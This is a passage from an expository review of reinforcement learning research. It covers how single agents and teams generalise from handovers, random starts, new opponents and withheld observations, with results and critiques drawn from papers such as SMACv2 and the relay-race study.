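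Normalisation could do this, as a small example shows. Suppose a batch contains only visits to location 6 with the key, and the agent picks the best action, moving right, nine times in ten. Moving right has an advantage of 0.006 and moving left has an advantage of −0.044. The mean is 0.001 and the standard deviation is 0.015, so normalising turns 0.006 into 0.33, which is more than fifty times as large. The common success is influential again, and the batch contains no failure to offset it.

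Larger batches are more likely to include a failure. They improved the test scores of agents trained on Q-values in Key2Door and Diversion but made little difference in the T-Maze.

Suau also repeated the signal-swapping test. After 100,000 steps in the T-Maze, agents trained on Q-values largely ignored the signal except at the start, while agents trained on advantages used it throughout. The Q-value agents also settled on one path for each colour, whereas the advantage agents kept using several equally short paths. If an agent's paths keep varying, its location is a poor substitute for the signal, so remembering the signal helps however the algorithm weights its samples. The experiments don't separate this effect from that of the reweighting in the proof.

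The proof's assumption about Q-values can also fail in practice, because a network that estimates them may ignore the same variables that the policy ignores. Suau draws no conclusions about more complex environments.

### Taking over in the middle of a run

Choosing a fair starting state for the agent is harder in a larger environment. A state picked at random may be one that no agent could recover from, such as a robot already falling over, and failure there would be weak evidence of poor generalisation. One solution is to take states from the middle of another competent agent's run.

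Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) introduced this method, which they called "agent swaps", in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained DQN agents on screen images from a copy of the Atari game Amidar, in which a player earns points for each new line segment it covers on a grid while avoiding five enemies. They then had a trained agent take over partway through a game from a different agent or a human player, or continue after 10 or 20 random moves of its own. They also edited the game to create positions that normal play could never produce, and these hurt performance more than the handovers did. In one example, filling in a single line segment beforehand cut the agent's reward by an order of magnitude, even though it left the agent slightly closer to finishing the level.

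When the edits filled in several segments or moved the player's starting position, the agent mostly stood still, often until the game ended. In the T-Maze, by contrast, the agent heads for the wrong goal. One would expect aimless behaviour if training covered only a narrow range of states, though a misleading cue could also have left the agent stuck.

Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, tested the handover systematically with four robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo: Humanoid, the two-legged Walker2d, the one-legged Hopper and the four-legged Ant. For each robot they trained ten agents with each of four algorithms, 160 agents in all. The algorithms were PPO, a variant of PPO designed to withstand disturbed observations (SA-PPO for Humanoid, ATLA-PPO for the others), and the off-policy algorithms SAC and TD3. Unlike TD3, SAC rewards the agent for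 keeping its actions varied.

Lan and colleagues used each agent in turn as the stranger. They recorded 200 of its runs, kept the 100 with the highest returns, and sampled five states from each. Another agent then continued from those states, and it failed if the simulator ended the episode early, usually because the robot had fallen. The table gives the failure rates, in per cent, for agents that took over from strangers trained with the same algorithm, with the strangers' own failure rates from the same states in brackets.

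| Robot | SAC | TD3 | PPO | SA-PPO or ATLA-PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanoid | 38.0 (0.9) | 60.5 (0.6) | 81.6 (3.9) | 77.0 (0.1) |
| Walker2d | 26.9 (0.8) | 36.9 (0.3) | 70.1 (0.0) | 76.2 (0.6) |
| Hopper | 32.6 (0.4) | 19.8 (0.5) | 56.5 (0.9) | 39.5 (0.0) |
| Ant | 2.7 (0.6) | 10.0 (1.1) | 3.5 (1.0) | 3.8 (1.3) |

Agents trained with the same algorithm but different random seeds often could not continue each other's runs. Taking over from an agent trained with a different algorithm could be even harder. In Humanoid, TD3 agents failed on 96.2 per cent of the states they took over from SA-PPO agents. Agents had little difficulty in Ant, which has four legs and seldom falls over. Failure rates varied widely, with SAC's in Humanoid averaging 38.0 per cent with a standard deviation of 33.9 percentage points.

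The strangers' own low failure rates show that a competent policy exists for these states, which makes the comparison fair. Tests that move the agent to random positions lack this check. For example, *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests an agent in BabyAI, a grid world with written missions, by starting it at ten random positions in every room that a pretrained policy can reach. Success from a new position often takes a substantially different strategy, so a low score could partly reflect a harder task.

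The off-policy algorithms did better than PPO on three of the four robots, which fits the grid-world results. But TD3, which also learns from a replay buffer, still failed on most Humanoid handovers, so storing old experience is not enough by itself. Lan and colleagues suggest that SAC did best because it encourages exploration.

Lan and colleagues also observed that each agent kept the robot balanced by holding its upper body in a fixed posture, which differed from agent to agent. An agent that takes over has to move the robot from the previous agent's posture into its own without falling. The researchers plotted the states of six Humanoid agents and found that the six sets barely overlapped.

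### Misleading cue or unfamiliar posture?

Suau and colleagues cite the relay results as a simple form of policy confounding. They argue that an agent that always runs in the same posture can tie its actions to features of that posture that have nothing to do with balance. That is possible, but the relay test cannot confirm it, because a stranger's state differs from the agent's own in many joint angles and speeds at once. Nobody changed one of these while holding the rest fixed, as the signal-swapping test did. The agent may instead never have learned what to do in the stranger's posture.

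The agents' value estimates lend some support to this second reading. In Humanoid, SAC agents assigned their own states an average value of 590. For states taken from other SAC agents, the average was 305 when the agent being tested went on to succeed and 103 when it went on to fail. An agent that ignored the differences in another agent's posture would have valued that posture as highly as its own. The evidence is weaker for Hopper, where the corresponding figures are 363, 355 and 337.

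The relay test also provides little evidence about coordination, despite its name. The stranger stops acting before the agent takes over, so the agent never has to respond to anyone else's choices.

Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, applied a similar idea to language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They took problems that a model could already solve, cut off its reasoning partway, inserted the opening of its reasoning about a different problem, and let it continue. The 15 open-weight models they tested, with up to 32 billion parameters, recovered an average of 74.9 per cent of the time on mathematics problems that every model had solved in all eight attempts.

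Ordinary test scores predicted recovery poorly. AM-Thinking-32B had the best mathematics score, 82.6 per cent, but recovered 33.4 per cent of the time. The much smaller Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4 per cent of the time despite a mathematics score of 59.9 per cent. The inserted text is misleading as well as unexpected, so these failures too have more than one possible cause.

### Practising from unusual positions

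As a first remedy, Lan and colleagues trained SAC, the best performer in the relay test, by starting about nine in ten episodes from states that other trained agents had reached. When those states came from one other agent, the failure rate in Humanoid when taking over from SAC strangers rose from 38.0 to 55.7 per cent, perhaps because the new agent overfitted to that one example. The rate fell to 24.0 per cent with four source agents and 11.4 per cent with eight, but sixteen brought no further improvement.

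Training sixteen extra agents takes a lot of compute, so Self-Trajectory Augmentation (STA) uses states from the agent's own training instead. It saves states from which the agent earned high rewards over the next 50 steps, and starts some later episodes from them. To choose a starting state, the algorithm samples a handful of saved states and takes the one the agent currently values least, on the grounds that the agent once did well from there but its value estimate has since dropped. The table shows the percentage failure rates in Humanoid.

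| Strangers' algorithm | Ordinary SAC | SAC with sixteen extra agents | SAC with STA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAC | 38.0 | 13.2 | 5.8 |
| TD3 | 33.6 | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| PPO | 48.8 | 25.0 | 10.0 |
| SA-PPO | 83.8 | 58.1 | 25.2 |

STA did not lower the agents' ordinary returns, and it needed no more simulated steps than plain SAC, about a seventeenth of the sixteen-agent method's total. When the algorithm picked saved states at random instead of choosing the least valued candidate, the failure rate on SAC strangers rose from 5.8 to 19.7 per cent.

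On the simpler robots, the extra agents worked better, reducing the failure rate against SAC strangers to 5.4 per cent in Walker2d and 2.6 per cent in Hopper, compared with 7.3 and 9.8 per cent for STA. Other results in the same paper give STA failure rates of 9.6 and 14.1 per cent, so its exact benefit on these two robots is uncertain.

Each STA agent still ran in a single posture of its own, but it could now return to that posture from another agent's. As with extra practice for the office robot, the improvement doesn't show whether the original problem was unfamiliar postures or a misleading feature.

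Random opening moves achieve something similar without saved states. In Amidar, Witty and colleagues found that starting each training episode with 50 random actions almost doubled the agent's reward, both after handovers from human players and in the edited games. Training for longer slightly reduced the agent's ability to generalise.

*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024; revised 2026) developed this into a method called Explore-Go. Each training episode begins with a random number of pure exploration steps, which ignore the reward. The agent then takes over where exploration ended and learns only from what happens next.

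Four small levels illustrate the problem, each with its own background colour and starting position. On the best path through each level, the colour predicts the best action perfectly. A PPO agent mastered all four levels but failed on a level with a white background. An agent trained with Explore-Go did much better, because it had been in enough positions on every background that the colour no longer predicted what to do. As in the T-Maze, the correlation came from the agent's own policy, but this experiment tested more than a change of path, because no policy could have produced a white background during training. The same is true of the larger experiments in Four Rooms, a grid of connected rooms, where the test levels combined doorways and goals that the agent had never met together. Explore-Go improved test scores there with both PPO and DQN.

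DQN agents that explored throughout training visited more of Four Rooms than Explore-Go agents did, but they generalised worse and their value estimates were less accurate. Weltevrede and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, though they acknowledge that their results do not fully isolate the reason. DQN estimates the value of an action partly from its estimate for the next state. An exploratory step can lead to a state where the agent has never tried the action its policy now favours, so DQN learns from a guess. With Explore-Go, the agent continues from the unusual state under its own policy and observes what that action leads to.

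## Experiments that put a trained team into unfamiliar situations

An experimenter can also keep a trained team together and change the situation it faces. If performance drops, clashing conventions are an unlikely cause, because the members still have the partners they trained with. The drop could still come from a spurious cue, narrow state coverage or a harder task.

Placing the team in a state that it could have reached by itself is an out-of-trajectory test. Giving it a new opponent is an out-of-distribution test, because the agents in a Dec-POMDP are the members of the team, so an opponent's behaviour is part of the environment's transition function T. Much of the evidence on teams comes from out-of-distribution tests of this kind.

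### Unit tests in a kitchen

Programmers check software with unit tests, which are small cases with a known right answer. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen based on a video game. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, pour the soup into a dish and serve it.

Each test puts the trained agent in a situation where the right move is obvious to a person, and checks whether the agent makes it within a time limit. Some tests use unusual partners, such as one who has stopped moving. In the others, called state robustness tests, the right move is nearly the same whoever the partner is. For example, a finished soup has been left on a counter, the agent is holding something useless, or the counters are unusually cluttered. These tests are out-of-trajectory because the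 original rules let players put objects on counters, so the situations could arise in an ordinary game.

No agent trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65 per cent. A scripted planner scored 86 per cent on the state tests, so most of them could be passed. Some agents failed only because there were irrelevant dishes on the counters.

This was hard to detect from average reward. When Knott and colleagues started training episodes from positions recorded in games between humans, the agents did better on the unit tests, but their average reward with new partners stayed the same or fell. A designer who looked only at average reward would have seen no reason to make the change.

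Each of these agents used PPO to learn alongside a fixed model of a human player. The partner never adapted, so this was not team training in the full sense. The state tests are still relevant to teams because success in them depends little on the partner.

### Searching for starting positions where a team fails

Someone has to think of each unit test. In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) automate the search for coordination failures in teams whose members each estimate the value of their own actions, as DQN agents do. Since all the members receive the same reward, their estimates of the return from a given state should be roughly equal. If one agent's estimate is 100 and its partner's is 20, at least one of them seems to be wrong.

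For a starting state s, let Qᵢᵐᵃˣ(s) be the value that agent i assigns to its best action, given what it observes. The disagreement in the team is the sum of the differences over all pairs of agents:

D(s) = Σ |Qᵢᵐᵃˣ(s) − Qⱼᵐᵃˣ(s)|.

The method, called DisQ (for "disagreeing Q-values"), has four steps:

1. Run the team from 25 starting states, record D for each, and set a threshold at the 90th percentile.
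2. Generate a new starting state, either at random or with a genetic algorithm, which recombines and alters the starting positions that led to the lowest rewards.
3. Compute D for the new state and discard the state if D is below the threshold. This requires no simulation.
4. Otherwise, run a full episode and count it as a failure if the total reward falls below a cutoff.

Gross and colleagues put trained teams into unfamiliar situations in four small environments. In Simple Spread, two to six agents have to cover a set of landmarks without colliding. In Speaker Listener, one agent cannot move and has to tell the other which landmark to go to. In Coin Collector, agents collect coins together, and in Knight Wizard Zombies, a knight and a wizard hold off zombies. For each environment, the researchers trained some teams with one shared network and others with a separate network for each agent.

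The teams rarely failed from random starting states. When failure meant a reward more than two standard deviations below the team's mean, failure rates ranged from 0 to 4.7 per cent for shared networks and from 0 to 5.6 per cent for separate ones. Gross and colleagues used a different cutoff to compare search methods. It counts the worst 5 per cent of random episodes as failures, so random testing has a failure rate of about 5 per cent by construction. The table shows the percentage of executed episodes that failed, for some of the environments.

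| Environment and networks | Random | Random with DisQ | Genetic | Genetic with DisQ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speaker Listener, shared | 5.0 | 10.9 | 8.0 | 18.2 |
| Speaker Listener, separate | 5.0 | 11.4 | 10.8 | 22.7 |
| Simple Spread, 2 agents, separate | 5.0 | 8.5 | 15.0 | 20.3 |
| Simple Spread, 3 agents, shared | 5.0 | 3.4 | 20.7 | 5.9 |
| Coin Collector, separate | 5.6 | 5.2 | 6.7 | 4.9 |
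| Knight Wizard Zombies, separate | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.4 | 5.5 |

DisQ found failures more efficiently in most versions of Speaker Listener and Simple Spread, but when three agents shared a network it filtered out many of the starts that led to failure. It made no difference in Knight Wizard Zombies, where the agents' starting positions account for only 0.4 per cent of the variation in reward, so no way of choosing them could have achieved much.

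Gross and colleagues define a coordination failure as one that arises when agents make incompatible choices, even though each picks the action it values most. However, they measure failure by low reward, which they acknowledge can also result from a single agent's poor play, and the paper has no test that separates the two causes. As a partial check, they counted visible mishaps. In two-agent Simple Spread with separate networks, agents collided in 47.6 per cent of failed episodes and 21.7 per cent of the rest. In Speaker Listener, the listener ended up nearest the wrong landmark in about 99 per cent of failed episodes, but also in about 64 per cent of the rest.

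Differences between agents' value estimates are also an uncertain sign of poor coordination. In Speaker Listener, only the speaker knows which landmark is the goal, so the two agents may expect different returns simply because they have different information. Agents can also make similar estimates that are both wrong. In one Simple Spread episode that Gross and colleagues examined, both agents expected a return of about −40 and their estimates differed by 4.5, but the team earned −83. Discounting may account for part of the gap between expected and actual return, but the agents' shared error was still much larger than their disagreement.

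All the test states are valid starting positions under the original rules. They may not be very unfamiliar, since the teams presumably trained from the same range of positions. The search finds starting positions within that range where a team does badly, but it misses failures that develop later. In two-agent Simple Spread with separate networks, 59.5 per cent of failures showed a large disagreement only after the episode had begun.

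### Starting StarCraft battles from new positions

In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Coordination through Common Operating Picture Integration*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested trained teams from starting positions outside the training range. They used the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of small battles in which each agent controls one unit and sees only its surroundings. On one of their maps, a flying scout and ten ground units hunt a single enemy. During training, the scout and the enemy always start together in one of the four corners, and the ground units start scattered across the map.

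Yu and colleagues compared their training method with several others. QMIX trains each agent to estimate the value of its own actions and combines these estimates into one for the team. Its agents do not communicate. NDQ adds messages whose meaning the agents learn. Another method is QMIX with agents that also see the full state of the battle. Yu and colleagues' method trains agents to reconstruct that state from a known initial state, their own observations and their teammates' messages. The table shows the percentage of battles won.

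| Method | Training starts | Scout near the enemy's corner | Scout and enemy together anywhere | Scout in the middle, far from the enemy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QMIX | 62.6 | 60.4 | 37.9 | 27.8 |
| NDQ | 88.9 | 68.5 | 19.3 | 0.3 |
| QMIX with full state | 96.6 | 94.2 | 55.8 | 60.2 |
| Yu and colleagues' method | 98.0 | 95.6 | 68.6 | 71.4 |

NDQ teams beat plain QMIX teams by 26 percentage points from the training starts, but almost never won when the scout began in the middle. A spurious cue might explain this failure. In training, the scout's starting position always revealed the enemy's, so the ground units could have learned to head for wherever the scout began. This would be an *environment artefact*, an incidental feature of the training set-up that agents can use as a cue. It comes from how the map places units, whereas policy confounding comes from the team's own policy.

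The scores alone don't show why the teams lost. NDQ teams lost most of their battles even when the scout and the enemy started together somewhere new, where the scout's position still indicated the enemy's. Perhaps they had too little experience away from the corners, or perhaps their messages could only indicate one of the four corners. The last starting arrangement is also harder in itself because the scout has to find the enemy first. But the search can't fully explain the drop in wins, since agents with access to the full state didn't need to search and still won 36 percentage points fewer battles than in training.

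Each new start changes several things at once, so a drop in score isn't enough to identify which cue failed. A more informative test would put the enemy in one corner and the scout in another, so that every position is familiar and only the pairing is new. If a frozen team's ground units went to the scout's corner, that would be good evidence that they relied on the scout's position.

Yu and colleagues conclude that teams are more robust when they have more information about the battle. Their results on a second scouting map mostly support this, but those on a third map, where three ranged units fight five melee units, are mixed. Plain QMIX, QMIX with the full state and the researchers' method all won at least 99.7 per cent of battles from the training starts. From one of the new starts, plain QMIX won 63.0 per cent, QMIX with the full state won 16.2 per cent and the researchers' method won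 12.9 per cent. More information may help a team adapt, but it also gives the team more regularities to depend on.

These tests keep the rules of combat and change the distribution of starting states. Yu and colleagues call them out-of-distribution but do not say whether a team could reach the new positions in normal play. On the scouting map, the layout with the scout in the middle seems reachable, because the scout could fly there by itself. A team probably could not reach a layout with the enemy far from any corner, because the enemy on that map mostly stays where it starts. Starting the scout in the middle still differs from normal play, in which it would have seen the enemy on the way there.

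### Changing the opponent

The standard StarCraft opponent offers little variety to learn from. *SMAClite* (2023) reports that changing the difficulty setting on three SMAC maps did not change the enemy's behaviour or the rewards, down to the tenth decimal place. The built-in AI apparently never gives the enemy units orders. They follow a single instruction in the map file to advance on a fixed point and attack what they meet.

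*Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Byeon and colleagues, 2026) varied the opponent in SMAX, a reimplementation of SMAC that runs on graphics processors and has its own scripted enemy. Teams trained with MAPPO and QMIX won nearly every battle against that default enemy, but their win rates fell sharply when the enemy used other strategies.

Training against several opponents did not solve the problem. Kim and colleagues built 63 enemy scripts that varied in such things as whether the enemy shoots, which unit it attacks and where it moves. Combining these with three starting distances between the teams gave 189 configurations. They trained on 3, 10 or 30 of them and tested on others, using five battle scenarios and eight training runs for each. They call their proposed remedy LEICA. The table gives average win rates in per cent.

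| Training configurations | MAPPO, seen | MAPPO, unseen | LEICA, seen | LEICA, unseen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 75.7 | 66.5 | 94.9 | 89.4 |
| 10 | 53.7 | 19.7 | 76.1 | 55.1 |
| 30 | 53.5 | 17.2 | 63.5 | 33.9 |

The rows have different test opponents, so they don't show that training on more opponents makes a team worse. The seen and unseen opponents may also differ in difficulty. Five of the 30 training configurations have an enemy that never shoots, but none of the corresponding test configurations do. That can explain only part of the gap. Even if MAPPO teams won every battle against those five, they would still have won 44 per cent against the other 25, compared with 17 per cent against the unseen opponents.

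LEICA encourages agents to steer the enemy. It separates quantities that a team's actions change immediately (such as its own positions and the enemy's health) from those that the enemy mostly controls (such as the enemy's positions). A network learns to predict how the second group will change, and LEICA measures how sensitive this prediction is to each quantity in the first. An agent receives a bonus when its action changes the influential quantities more than its actions do on average. As training goes on, the bonus gives more weight to quantities that matter for winning. When Kim and colleagues removed the bonus from a version trained on ten configurations, its win rate against unseen opponents fell to 28.1 per cent.

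Averaged over all three training sizes, LEICA raised the win rate against unseen opponents to 59.5 per cent, from 34.5 per cent with MAPPO. Most of that improvement came from teams being stronger overall, because the win rate against seen opponents also rose, from 61.0 to 78.2 per cent. The gap between seen and unseen opponents narrowed from 26.5 to 18.7 percentage points, so LEICA teams were also somewhat less affected by unfamiliar opponents.

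These tests are all out-of-distribution, because a new enemy script changes the transition function and some configurations also change the starting distance. Part of the failure could still have an out-of-trajectory cause, since an enemy that moves differently leads the team into positions it rarely encountered in training. To separate the two causes, an experimenter could record positions from battles against the new enemy, then start the team in those positions against the old enemy. If the team lost those battles as well, the positions themselves would be part of the problem.

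Unfamiliar opponents can be trained teams as well as scripts. *SLICR* (2026) describes a StarCraft set-up in which the enemies include teams trained with several different algorithms and then frozen. Some of these teams are kept back for testing.

### Would more exploration help?

Knott and colleagues suspect that their agents failed because an agent that has found a rewarding strategy has no incentive to explore further. More exploration might therefore help, and taking random actions did help single agents in some of the grid worlds. In a team, however, each agent's exploration makes its partners' experience less reliable.

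Too much exploration can teach a team to avoid the coordination it needs. In an invented example, ten agents earn a shared reward of 1 if they all lift a load at the same moment, and 0 if any of them fails to. Any agent can instead call off the attempt, which earns the team 0.5. If exploration makes each agent fail to lift one time in ten, an agent that lifts will find that its nine partners all lift too with probability 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. Calling off the attempt then has the higher expected reward, so the agents learn to do that. If they explore half as much, the probability is about 0.63 and lifting has the higher expected reward.

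Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found a loss of cooperation in a much larger group. They placed 900 agents on a grid, all using the same DQN, and had each repeatedly play a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two defectors earn 0. A defector who meets a cooperator earns 1 + D, and the cooperator loses D. Each agent sees only its own last action and its neighbours' last actions.

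A *temperature* controls how much an agent explores. At a high temperature the agent chooses almost at random, and at a low one it nearly always takes the action it values more. Weng and Lee lowered the temperature during training, froze the network, and measured how often agents cooperated. The more the agents had explored in training, the less they cooperated afterwards. Larger replay buffers raised cooperation when exploration was low, but cooperation still fell as exploration increased.

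Weng and Lee attribute the collapse in cooperation to the shared network, which has to learn from the conflicting experience of hundreds of exploring agents. As exploration increased, the difference between the network's values for cooperating and defecting shrank towards zero. When they used ten separate networks instead, each serving 90 agents, cooperation partly recovered at high levels of exploration. But these agents cooperated much less overall, so Weng and Lee defined a collapse as cooperation below 15 per cent for them and below 55 per cent for the single network.

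A simpler explanation may be that agents learned to defect because defecting was better among heavy explorers. In any single round, defecting earns a higher payoff whatever the neighbour does. Cooperation is worthwhile only if it makes neighbours more likely to cooperate later, and neighbours who act at random don't respond to it. Weng and Lee argue that incentives cannot be the cause, since cooperation fell even when the payoffs were fixed, but exploration changes how much an agent gains from cooperating even if the payoffs stay the same.

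It is also unclear how much of the decline reflects what the agents had learned. The main tests left some randomness in their choices, which affects results more when the two actions have nearly equal values. Weng and Lee report a further check in which the agents always took the higher-valued action, but they describe it as setting the temperature to 1. Under their formula, a temperature of 1 makes choices more random than the 0.1 used in the main tests.

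The result does not directly apply to teams with a shared reward, because their members gain nothing by exploiting one another. It is still evidence against assuming that more exploration always helps. Weng and Lee kept cooperation stable at high levels of exploration by telling the agents the current temperature and how far training had progressed. In the lifting example, the team could instead let only one agent explore at a time. The others would then see the lift succeed nine times in ten and keep lifting, but the team would not practise recovering when two members make mistakes at the same time.

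## Tests of whether coordinating agents use what they observe

Starting a team from new positions seldom reveals which cue the agents relied on. Withholding information from them is a more direct test. If agents that can't see the battlefield can learn to win on a map, a high win rate on that map is no evidence that ordinary agents act on what they see.

Such a test evaluates the task more than any one team. It shows that agents can succeed without observations, but agents that receive observations may still have learned to use them.

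### When a timer is enough

The agent in "Watch the Time" could follow the clock because nothing in its world varied. The same holds for a team if the starting state, the transitions and the observations are all deterministic. Every episode under an optimal deterministic policy is then identical, so each agent could follow a fixed list of actions, one for each step, without using its observations. This open-loop policy achieves the best possible return.

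This argument fails when the environment is random. Suppose an enemy appears on the left or the right with equal probability, and the team wins only if it goes to the correct side. A team that follows a fixed list of actions wins half the time, while a team that looks first always wins. But if the enemy appears on the left in 95 per cent of episodes, the best fixed list wins 95 per cent of the time, and looking raises the win rate by only five percentage points.

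Most SMAC maps are nearly deterministic, because the same units start from the same positions in every episode. A little randomness remains because StarCraft II executes the units' actions in a random order (Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues, 2023, *JaxMARL*).

### StarCraft by the clock

In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Moalla and colleagues (2022) trained StarCraft agents that saw only the time step and their own identity. They compared these open-loop agents with agents that had the usual observations as well as the time step. They used MAPPO first, then QMIX on the maps that open-loop MAPPO had not completely solved, with three training runs for each method.

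| Battle | What the open-loop agents achieved |
| --- | --- |
| 2 stalkers and 3 zealots on each side | MAPPO matched the sighted agents |
| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots on each side, with or without a colossus | MAPPO matched the sighted agents |
| Banelings and zerglings on each side | MAPPO matched the sighted agents |
| 8 marines against 9, and 27 against 30 | High win rates, but well below those of sighted agents |
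| 2 colossi against 64 zerglings | MAPPO learned nothing, QMIX did well |
| A mixed force against a larger one (the map MMM2) | QMIX did well |
| 6 zealots in a corridor against 24 zerglings | No good policy |
| 5 marines against 6 | No good policy |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | No good policy |
| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots against 3 stalkers and 6 zealots | No good policy |

Agents can therefore win several of these battles by repeating a memorised sequence. On a map with fixed starts, units that all fire at one enemy and then all switch to the next may only have learned whom to shoot at each step, even though they appear to be coordinating on what they see.

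The open-loop agents still had some information about nearby enemies, however. SMAC gives each agent a list of the actions it can currently take, and the list includes attacking an enemy only when that enemy is within range. Ellis and colleagues let the open-loop agents keep this list. When they later designed a harder challenge that hides enemies from some agents, they found that hiding enemies made little difference until they removed the list. The list may therefore have contributed to some of the open-loop victories.

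Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2023) also trained QMIX teams that received observations to near-perfect play, recorded thousands of episodes, and trained a second network to predict the QMIX network's Q-values. They hid every feature of the units on both sides, which left the second network with little information except how far the episode had progressed. The later version of *SMACv2* gives the errors as a share of the average Q-value. When three stalkers fought five zealots, the error was 3.7 per cent with all these features hidden and 2.5 per cent with nothing hidden. On the corridor map, the figures were 7.8 and 3.7 per cent. The highest error was 21 per cent, for five marines against six, but it was 14 per cent there even with nothing hidden.

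Ellis and colleagues take the low errors as evidence that even the teams on harder maps may not have learned policies that generalise. The errors fit the theory of policy confounding, because all the recorded episodes follow the team's own trajectories, where the time step should predict a great deal. But predicting a value is easier than choosing an action. The corridor team's average Q-value was 7.0, and the typical error with everything hidden was 0.55. If the best action were worth 7.0 and the next best 6.8, an error that large could hide the difference. That may be why the time step predicts value well on the corridor map even though open-loop agents never learned to win there.

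### Redesigning the battles

SMACv2, the benchmark that came out of this work, randomises unit types and starting positions in each episode, so an agent's type and position are no longer known in advance. In some episodes the two sides start in mirrored positions, and in others the enemy surrounds the team. Units also have sight and attack ranges close to those in the real game, whereas SMAC gave every type the same ranges.

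Open-loop agents failed to learn a good policy on any of the new maps, including those where agents that received observations won often. On the three new maps tested, hiding all the features raised the error in predicting Q-values by 12 to 18 per cent of the average Q-value, compared with at most about 7 per cent on the original maps.

Random starts force agents to use what they observe, but not necessarily to consider what their teammates know. In SMAC, an agent can usually see every enemy it can shoot. Ellis and colleagues therefore added a challenge in which the first agent to spot an enemy can always see it, while each teammate can see it only with probability p. Agents that can't see the enemy would have to infer its presence from what their teammates do. In the tests, six agents fought five enemies and were not given the list of available actions. The teams nearly solved some versions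 at p = 1 but struggled to reach even modest win rates at p = 0.

MessySMAC, a second redesign, keeps the original maps. In *Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability*, Phan, Ritz and colleagues (2023) had agents act at random on those maps and recorded the first five steps of 1,000 episodes. The opening observations were so similar across episodes that the time step alone distinguished them from later ones. These agents had no routine, so the link between time and observations was an artefact of the environment's fixed start. A trained team's routine can extend that link through the rest of the episode.

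MessySMAC weakens the link by making the agents take random actions before the episode officially begins, and it also flips the sign of some measurements. Every method Phan and colleagues tested won less often as either kind of randomness increased. But the battles also become harder, for instance because the enemy can ambush the team during its random opening moves, so the lower win rates are not direct evidence that the methods had relied on time.

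### Agents that see nothing at all

In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera and colleagues took away the time step as well. They invented the Prediction Game, which explicitly rewards agents for anticipating each other. At each step, an agent sees what its two neighbours did on the previous step. It then picks an action of its own and predicts what each of the other agents is doing at that moment. The team's reward measures the accuracy of these predictions:

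Rₜ = 1/(N − 1) × Σᵢ 1[â₋ᵢ = a₋ᵢ],

where N is the number of agents, â₋ᵢ stands for agent i's predictions, a₋ᵢ for what the others actually did, and the bracket equals 1 when they match.

Tessera and colleagues trained four agents together with IPPO, each with its own network. Some teams had recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step, and others had memoryless feed-forward ones. Each type also had a blind version that received no observations, not even of its own past actions. After training, the researchers replaced two agents with partners that followed fixed patterns. The table gives average scores over ten training runs, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

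| Agents | With the partners they trained with | With two fixed partners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recurrent | 9.97 (9.92–10.03) | 4.80 (4.41–5.20) |
| Feed-forward | 9.59 (9.55–9.63) | 4.04 (3.26–4.81) |
| Blind recurrent | 8.94 (8.91–8.97) | 4.57 (4.18–4.95) |
| Blind feed-forward | 9.23 (9.12–9.34) | 4.62 (4.25–4.99) |

A blind feed-forward network receives the same input at every step, so it can't base its actions on how much time has passed. At best, each agent in such a team sticks to one action and learns which actions the others have settled on. This alone scored 9.23, so the game barely requires observations. Observations still helped, since both types of sighted agent scored higher than both types of blind agent.

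Tessera and colleagues conclude that the sighted agents also learned to ignore what they saw, citing low mutual information between the agents' observations and actions. The maximum is 8 bits, because an agent chooses among four options for its own action and for each of three predictions, giving 4⁴ = 256 combinations. But low mutual information is weak evidence in this game. If all the agents keep repeating the same action, neither observations nor actions vary much, so the mutual information is close to zero no matter how the network would respond to a neighbour who acted differently.

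The fixed partners supply that missing variation. If the sighted agents had learned to read their neighbours' behaviour, they should have outscored the blind agents when playing with these partners, but all four intervals overlap. This comparison is more informative than the size of the drop, because the formula for the fixed partners specifies their actions but not their predictions. If those predictions were mostly wrong, or did not count towards the reward, even perfect play by the other two agents would have scored well below 10.

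### Training with partners that can't adapt

Tessera and colleagues then trained new agents from scratch alongside two partners of this kind. Each partner i steps through the four actions in a loop and repeats each one kᵢ times:

aᵢ(t) = (i + ⌊t/kᵢ⌋ + φᵢ) mod 4.

The phase φᵢ, redrawn each episode, sets where in the loop the partner starts. For example, with i = 0, k = 3 and φ = 1, the partner plays 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0 and then repeats.

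The learning agents can't get such a partner to adopt a more convenient pattern, and they can't predict its actions from the timestep alone because the phase changes between episodes. Memory also helps. An agent that remembers only that this partner just played 2 does best to predict another 2, which is right two times in three. An agent that counts the repetitions can predict when the partner will change its action.

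Recurrent agents learned to predict these partners well. Memoryless agents did worse, and blind agents failed. Mutual information between observations and actions was much higher than in the first experiment, and so was that between the recurrent networks' memory and their actions. The same algorithm and kinds of network can therefore learn to use observations when a fixed habit is not enough.

### Is the benchmark at fault?

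Based on this contrast, Tessera and colleagues argue that when agents can succeed on a benchmark through arbitrary agreements, researchers should rethink the benchmark rather than the algorithm. They want researchers to adopt environments where agents can succeed only by attending to their observations and using memory to reason about other agents.

The experiments support part of this. They show that the networks can use observations, and that a high score in the Prediction Game isn't evidence of sophisticated reasoning about partners.

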